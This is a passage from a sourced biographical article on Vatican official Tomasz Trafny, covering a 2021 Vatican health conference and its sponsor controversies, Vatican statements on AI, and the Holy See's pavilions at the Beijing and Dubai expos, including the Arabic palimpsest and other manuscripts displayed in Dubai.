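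The sharpest dispute concerned COVID-19 vaccines whose makers had used cell lines derived from aborted fetuses. The Vatican allowed Catholics to take them but also called it a moral imperative to press companies for alternatives. Nobody raised this with the Pfizer and Moderna executives on the programme. Trafny replied that the companies "perfectly know" the Church's position. He also questioned the value of saying more:

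"No one cares today about our condemnations."

He has a point that condemnation may end the conversation. But the Vatican had asked for pressure, and a company can know the Church's view without feeling pressured by it.

The organisers also gave a "Pontifical Hero Award" to Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, and his team. Moderna was one of the conference's sponsors. Trafny said the company had responded to the emergency "without thinking first about the money". Deardurff answered that Moderna's revenue had risen from $60 million in 2019 to $800 million in 2020. Bancel told the conference that a $1 billion grant from the US government had allowed the company to take business risks.

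The Federalist, a conservative American magazine, called the series a biotech trade show. Its article is hostile and a poor guide to medicine, since it presents hydroxychloroquine as a suppressed COVID-19 treatment. Its complaint about sponsors is more specific. It reports that Smith sat on the boards of Sorrento and Celularity and held shares in both. Both companies also had speakers. In the newsletter, Sorrento's chief executive names his company's COVID-19 test and treatments and describes how patients could use them, and his short quotation is hard to distinguish from advertising. Smith told the Register that the series was meant to encourage dialogue about improving health, and that many speakers had accepted invitations before the pandemic. Her reply is a fair answer to the charge that she had built the event around vaccines, but it doesn't address the sponsors' interests.

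Results are hard to measure. Smith wrote in the newsletter that the conference had reached more than 1.25 billion people in 42 countries through social media and press coverage. *Exploring the Mind, Body and Soul*, by vFairs, which supplied the online platform, reports nearly 4,000 attendees and just over 155,000 live-stream views. The attendance and viewing figures are a better guide to how many people heard any of the arguments.

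In *The John Templeton Foundation Grant*, the Cura Foundation had also promised a special issue of the Council's journal, meetings for students at the pontifical universities and a newsletter. The newsletter appeared, and the Cura Foundation produced webinars. It is unclear whether the student meetings took place. The futurist Jamie Metzl recalls in *Human Genetic Engineering and the Catholic Church* that he was invited to write for the journal after he spoke at a small Vatican conference on genetic engineering, but the invitation may have been for a different issue.

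### Trafny on the brain and AI

Trafny's only printed statement on AI in English, Italian or Polish seems to be the clause in the newsletter essay that counts it among the means of human enhancement. Taken literally, this treats AI as something people apply to themselves. He does not address Ravasi's worry about machines escaping control or Suleyman's about weapons, but the mention is too brief to establish his view of AI. He may have said more in the recorded sessions.

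There is no developed statement from Trafny on the brain either. In a few sentences for the newsletter's page of quotations from Church figures, he said that the series had examined mind, body and soul and that there were "powerful bridges between science and faith". He did not side with either O'Connor or Musolino. Each name on that page comes before its quotation, so the longer text about care for creation, just above Trafny's name, is almost certainly by Dario Edoardo Viganò of the Vatican's academies of sciences and should not count as evidence of Trafny's views.

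### Who speaks for the Holy See on AI

Tighe, an Irish bishop and the Council's secretary (its second-ranking post), is the person who has spoken for it on AI. In a December 2021 interview, recorded in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), Tighe described how the subject reached the Vatican. It started with the Minerva Dialogues, small conversations with people from Silicon Valley that had been going on for about six years. European business leaders later approached Francis about AI, and the pope asked Tighe to follow up. The Council's own formal work began at the 2017 plenary. In September 2019 it held a conference on the digital age with the Vatican's office for human development.

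Tighe saw work, inequality and bias as the easiest issues for the Church, because Catholic social teaching already had categories for them. He was more interested in how AI makes people ask again what it is to be human. He also wanted the Church to begin with what it supports, such as human dignity, and to derive its objections from that. Trafny also disliked condemnation, but Tighe applied the idea to AI at length and in public. Two months earlier, Tighe had co-sponsored a symposium on AI and the human person with the German embassy to the Holy See (National Catholic Reporter, 2021).

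Tighe admitted that the Vatican was "not the most coordinated administrative unit". The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held its own conferences on AI, and the Pontifical Academy for Life had worked with Microsoft and IBM on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles. He hoped that the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy office, would bring these efforts together.

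A common text came in January 2025, three years after the interview. The Vatican's doctrinal office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Council's successor, jointly wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. The two prefects, Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two secretaries, Armando Matteo for doctrine and Tighe for culture. Trafny did not sign it, but only prefects and secretaries did, so this doesn't show whether he helped to draft it.

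By 2026 AI had become a priority for Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor. On 25 May he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter to the Church) of about 42,000 words on protecting the human person in the age of AI (Science Friday, *Pope Leo’s encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors*, 2026). At the launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny praised AI as a great accomplishment of human ingenuity (*Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, 2026). Tighe, by then an archbishop, was still speaking for the culture dicastery that spring, at a Vatican seminar on governing AI (Giribaldi and Rogacin, *Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican*, 2026). The Academy for Life also took up questions close to those of Trafny's roundtable in March, when it co-organised a Rome conference on the ethics of engineering life with about 40 invited participants and the theme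 "What is the human being?" (NCCR MSE, *International Conference Ethics of Engineering Life*).

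## The Holy See pavilion at Expo 2020 Dubai

Trafny said little in print about AI or the brain but spoke more freely about relations between Christians and Muslims, the subject of the Holy See's pavilion at Expo 2020 Dubai. He designed the pavilion with the architect Giuseppe Di Nicola. The pandemic delayed the expo by a year, and it ran from 1 October 2021 to 31 March 2022.

### World expositions and the deputy's job

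A World Expo is a fair lasting up to six months at which countries present themselves under a common theme, often in pavilions they build themselves. The first took place in London in 1851. According to the BIE, the intergovernmental body that regulates them, expos began as displays of industrial invention and now focus on challenges such as protecting the environment.

The Holy See takes part in world expos as a sovereign state. It was the only religious group with a formal place at the 2017 expo in Kazakhstan (Catholic News Agency, 2016). Popes have sent delegations since 1851, when they still ruled central Italy. Vatican Radio (2015) reports that one early delegation won an award in London for a machine that traced the reliefs of the catacombs, and that Paul VI had Michelangelo's *Pietà* shipped to New York for the 1964 fair. The website of the Holy See's 2015 pavilion in Milan said the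 Church wanted "to make her voice heard" on questions about the future, according to The Catholic Register's *At Expo 2015, Vatican pavilion offers space for learning, relaxation* (2015).

Each participating government has a commissioner general, who alone is responsible for organising and running its section. The general regulations in Expo 2020 Dubai's *BIE Registration Document* list deputy commissioners among a country's staff, so a deputy presumably did whatever work the commissioner assigned. Vatican Conference 2021 lists Trafny as deputy commissioner general "ad omnia" (Latin for "for everything") at both Beijing and Dubai, which suggests a wide remit.

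### Beijing, 2019

Trafny first served as deputy commissioner general for the International Horticultural Exhibition in Beijing, which ran from April to October 2019. The Chinese government had invited the Holy See, although the two have no formal diplomatic relations. Trafny and Ravasi, the commissioner general, were appointed on 18 October 2017, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Holy See Pavilion at the Beijing International Horticultural Exhibition* (2019). The Catholic Register reported that the Council dealt directly with Chinese officials and got help from Italian and Dutch embassy staff. Ravasi described the exchange as "purely cultural", in contrast to the dialogue between China's official and underground churches, according to AsiaNews (2019).

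The Holy See's pavilion at the 2019 Beijing Expo covered about 200 square metres and drew its message from *Laudato si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment. It contained two Vatican Library manuscripts on medicinal plants, a reproduction of Peter Wenzel's painting of Adam and Eve among about 200 animals, and an indoor hothouse. In Agenzia SIR's *Holy See Pavilion at 2019 Expo in Beijing*, the pavilion's coordinator, Kin Sheung Chiaretto Yan, explained that the manuscripts were chosen to show a kinship with Chinese herbal medicine, and the hothouse technology to suggest that faith and science do not conflict.

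Trafny's department existed to promote that second message, but his own part in the Beijing pavilion is unclear. His only publicly documented role was speaking at the press conference that presented it. The Dubai pavilion similarly had old scientific manuscripts chosen to interest the host country, a reproduction of a famous painting, and young volunteers as guides.

### From Assisi to Abu Dhabi

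The theme in Dubai was "Deepening the Connection" between peoples, cultures and faiths. In *The Holy See Pavilion at Expo 2020 Dubai* (2021), the Pontifical Council for Culture said the Holy See had decided to come despite the pandemic and the economic crisis, partly because this was the first world exposition in a Muslim-majority country of the Middle East. The council credited the design to both Trafny and Di Nicola, while Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, credits only Di Nicola and his firm. Di Nicola, the architect, may have shaped the space while Trafny, the priest, chose the contents, but neither seems to have explained how they divided the work.

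*Cardinal Ravasi* (Di Bussolo, 2022) describes the installation as a path between two meetings. It began with a reproduction of Giotto's fresco in Assisi of Saint Francis before Sultan al-Kamil of Egypt, whom Francis visited in 1219 during the Crusades. Trafny explained the choice to the Emirati newspaper The National in an interview in Ryan's *Ancient manuscripts from Vatican's secret archive on display at Expo 2020 Dubai*. He called the visit "an early example of a positive encounter between the two faiths" and said the two men had put aside their differences to discuss what they had in common.

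The fresco is less conciliatory than that, because it shows the story in which Francis offers to walk into a fire to prove his religion true and the sultan's clerics back away. The visit suits the pavilion's theme, since two men on opposite sides of a war met and talked, but the painting celebrates a contest that the Christian wins.

The path ended with the Document on Human Fraternity for World Peace and Living Together, which Pope Francis and Ahmad al-Tayyib, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, signed in Abu Dhabi on 4 February 2019. The pavilion displayed an English and Arabic edition with introductions by the pope and the ruler of Dubai. It also showed a film about the 2019 meeting and another about poverty and war in Africa, the Arab world and elsewhere. Trafny told Ryan that the ending should remind people of "the importance of fraternity and open dialogue".

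### Adam, the winds and the bridge

The Michelangelo reproduction was almost certainly of the *Creation of Adam*, the title given by the Council, Trafny and a volunteer who worked in the pavilion. The Italian news agency ANSA called it the *Last Judgement* "on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel", but the *Creation of Adam* is on the ceiling and the *Last Judgement* is on the altar wall. ANSA also described the copy as "high-tech", whereas Trafny said its makers had used the same style of brushes and the same techniques as Michelangelo. Only ANSA reports that the organisers covered the figures' intimate parts out of respect for local customs, but this is plausible because Italy partly covered a replica of Michelangelo's *David* in its own pavilion.

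The painting hung above a small enclosed room, with strips of wood and light around it. According to Khaleej Times, the strips stood for God's blessings descending on people throughout their lives.

The technology company NTT Data made a digital version of the Tower of the Winds, a Vatican building with a history in astronomy. Khaleej Times credits the Dominican priest Ignazio Danti with its frescoes of winds blowing through biblical scenes and with a north-south line on its floor. Sunlight crossing such a line shows when the equinox falls, so astronomers could use it to check how far the calendar had drifted. The tower supported the pavilion's claim that the Church had taken part in science, and it gave background for a manuscript on calendar reform.

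Other exhibits were more purely symbolic. One wall carried overlapping writing in many languages, which Trafny described as a journey from hieroglyphics to the languages of today. It included Braille and computer code, "the language of tomorrow". A sculpture showed small figures holding up a bridge while others met in the middle. In *Father Elias Marswanian Represents the Vatican at Expo 2020 Dubai* (Nasrallah, 2021), Marswanian, the Lebanese Franciscan who ran the pavilion day to day, explained that the three domes on top stood for the "three heavenly religions" and that the bridge needed builders on both sides. Khaleej Times instead described four arches in different styles: Indian-Arabic, Gothic, Roman and the Dubai Frame, a local landmark.

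### The manuscripts

The pavilion's argument about science relied on three original manuscripts from the Vatican Apostolic Library. The Council, Rome Reports' *Dubai Expo* (2022) and Catholic News Agency's *A 1,200-year-old Vatican Library manuscript is on display at Dubai Expo* all name the Library as the source. Ryan's article wrongly places the manuscripts in the Vatican's "secret archive", a separate institution that had dropped the word "Secret" from its name in 2019. Researchers can normally consult the oldest manuscript at the Library, but it had never left there before the Expo.

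That manuscript is a palimpsest, a parchment washed and reused for a new text. The erased text is part of an Arabic translation of a short Greek commentary by Theon of Alexandria. Only the first two pages of the translation survive. The commentary explains how to use the *Handy Tables*, which the astronomer Ptolemy had compiled in the second century for calculating the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. In the late ninth century, according to Catholic News Agency, monks from a Palestinian monastery bought the sheets as scrap at a market. They cut them up, washed them and copied Christian stories onto them in Syriac. The Library recovered the Arabic by photographing the pages under different wavelengths of light.

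The pages seem to be the translator's own working copy. Ptolemaeus Arabus et Latinus' *〈Sharḥ〉 Qawānīn al-nujūm al-ʿatīda*, a scholarly catalogue entry, reports the evidence from a 2023 study by Giuliano Giuffrida, András Németh and Delio Vania Proverbio. In four places the writer spelled out a Greek word in Arabic letters instead of translating it, and added the Greek above the line. A later scribe copying a finished translation would have had little reason to leave words untranslated. The handwriting of the Greek additions also appears to match that of a Greek copy of the tables in the same codex.

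The manuscript's link to Baghdad is less certain than visitors heard. Trafny told Ryan that "as far as we know" it was the only surviving manuscript from the House of Wisdom, a library and centre of learning in Baghdad. He dropped the qualification when he spoke to Rome Reports a few months later. Stephen Metzger of the Vatican Library also called it the only surviving evidence with a direct link to the House of Wisdom. Yet *Vatican Palimpsests Digital Recovery of Erased Identities*, Németh's page on the Library's website, describes the link as only probable. The Council dated the translation to about 800 to 830, while the 2023 study gives the second half of the eighth century as more likely. *Trismegistos 117928 = LDAB 117928*, a database record in the Digital Corpus of Literary Papyri, gives Palestine as the place of writing. The only firm date is 886, when the Syriac text written over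 the Arabic was finished. Even so, Németh considers the manuscript the earliest datable Arabic copy of a text other than the Quran.

Trafny was unsure how the manuscript had reached the Vatican and suggested to Ryan that someone had given it to a pope as a tribute or present. The Syriac book may have been such a gift, but the Arabic text was already under the Syriac one by then, so nobody can have meant it as a gift of Arab learning.

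The second manuscript was the *Liber abbaci* of Leonardo of Pisa, known as Fibonacci, which introduced the Hindu-Arabic numerals to Europe. Museo Galileo, a science museum in Florence, counts nineteen known copies, so the Vatican's is much less rare than the palimpsest. The third contained observations by the Portuguese astronomer Tomás de Orta (died 1594) on the Gregorian calendar reform. According to Ryan's article, the numerals reached the West in the thirteenth century and helped with the new calendar in the sixteenth. Trafny said the two later manuscripts show that the West still uses "Arabic mathematical systems in everyday life".

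The sequence illustrates the pavilion's message well. Greek astronomy passed into Arabic, mathematics from the Arab world passed into Latin, and the calendar that Catholic astronomers reformed depended on such calculations. Both religions inherited the results, so the history of science in either one has to include the other. But Trafny's account leaves out India, where the numerals began. The palimpsest also complicates the story, because the Arabic text was preserved only by accident, on a scrap that Christian monks scrubbed clean and reused for pious tales.

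Ravasi wanted the exchange to continue. He told Di Bussolo that scientific dialogue could still be one of the best ways for different cultures to meet, and that the Council was discussing the idea of the human being with representatives of Muslim culture.

### What Trafny said the pavilion was for

Trafny told Ryan that he and his colleagues had designed the pavilion around the relationship between Christianity and Islam, to "point out what unites us instead of focusing on what divides us". He added that the Holy See's presence was "more about culture and symbolism than anything else". He told Rome Reports that it was "probably the only non-commercial pavilion in the entire expo" and that it invited visitors to stop and reflect on dialogue and fraternity.

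He had shown the same preference for conversation over condemnation at the health conference five months before the opening. The drawback is that people who talk only about what they share learn little about how to live with their disagreements, such as who Jesus was or whether a believer may change religion. Still, starting with common ground was sensible with visitors who, as Marswanian found, sometimes had to ask what "saint" meant.

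The Holy See also had its own interests in Dubai, though not commercial ones. It was building closer relations with the United Arab Emirates, where it had opened an embassy. The European Parliament had urged member states to stay away from the expo over human rights, after condemning the country's treatment of migrant workers. Human Rights Watch said the UAE was using the event to promote an image of openness while crushing dissent. Trafny does not address these criticisms in either interview, though a pavilion about fraternity would have been a natural place to raise the treatment of workers.

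### Visitors, the national day and Osaka

Nobody seems to have published a visitor total for the pavilion, so the evidence of its reception comes from the people who ran it. Trafny told Rome Reports about two women who wanted to bring their children back to learn what dialogue means. Marco Demo, an Italian volunteer, wrote about his two weeks there in November 2021 for the Order of Friars Minor Conventual, the Franciscan order whose convent in Assisi trained the guides. He said that most of his conversations were with Muslims, who often asked about the *Creation of Adam*, and that this led to questions about the Catholic faith. By this account, talking with visitors was a large part of the pavilion's work, and the guides discussed religious differences with them.

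The Council had planned the Holy See's national day for 19 March 2022, but The National reported that it took place on 18 March. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, represented the Holy See. He called the expo a "real miracle" for bringing people together after the isolation of the pandemic. He also hoped visitors would get "at least a little taste of what the Catholic Church is", a more openly religious aim than Trafny's emphasis on culture and symbolism.

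Pope Francis put Archbishop Rino Fisichella of the Dicastery for Evangelization, the Vatican office for spreading the faith, in charge of the pavilion at the next world exposition, held in Osaka from April to October 2025. Fisichella chose two parish priests as his deputies, Pietro Bongiovanni from Rome and Nuno de Lima from Osaka, according to the Holy See Press Office's *The Holy See to participate in the EXPO in Osaka in 2025*. The theme was "Beauty brings Hope", and the main exhibit was Caravaggio's *Deposition*, according to Jubilee 2025's *Osaka Expo*. The change of office does not necessarily reflect on Trafny's work in Dubai, since the job had moved between offices before, and the Vatican's office for justice and peace had organised the pavilion in Kazakhstan in 2017.
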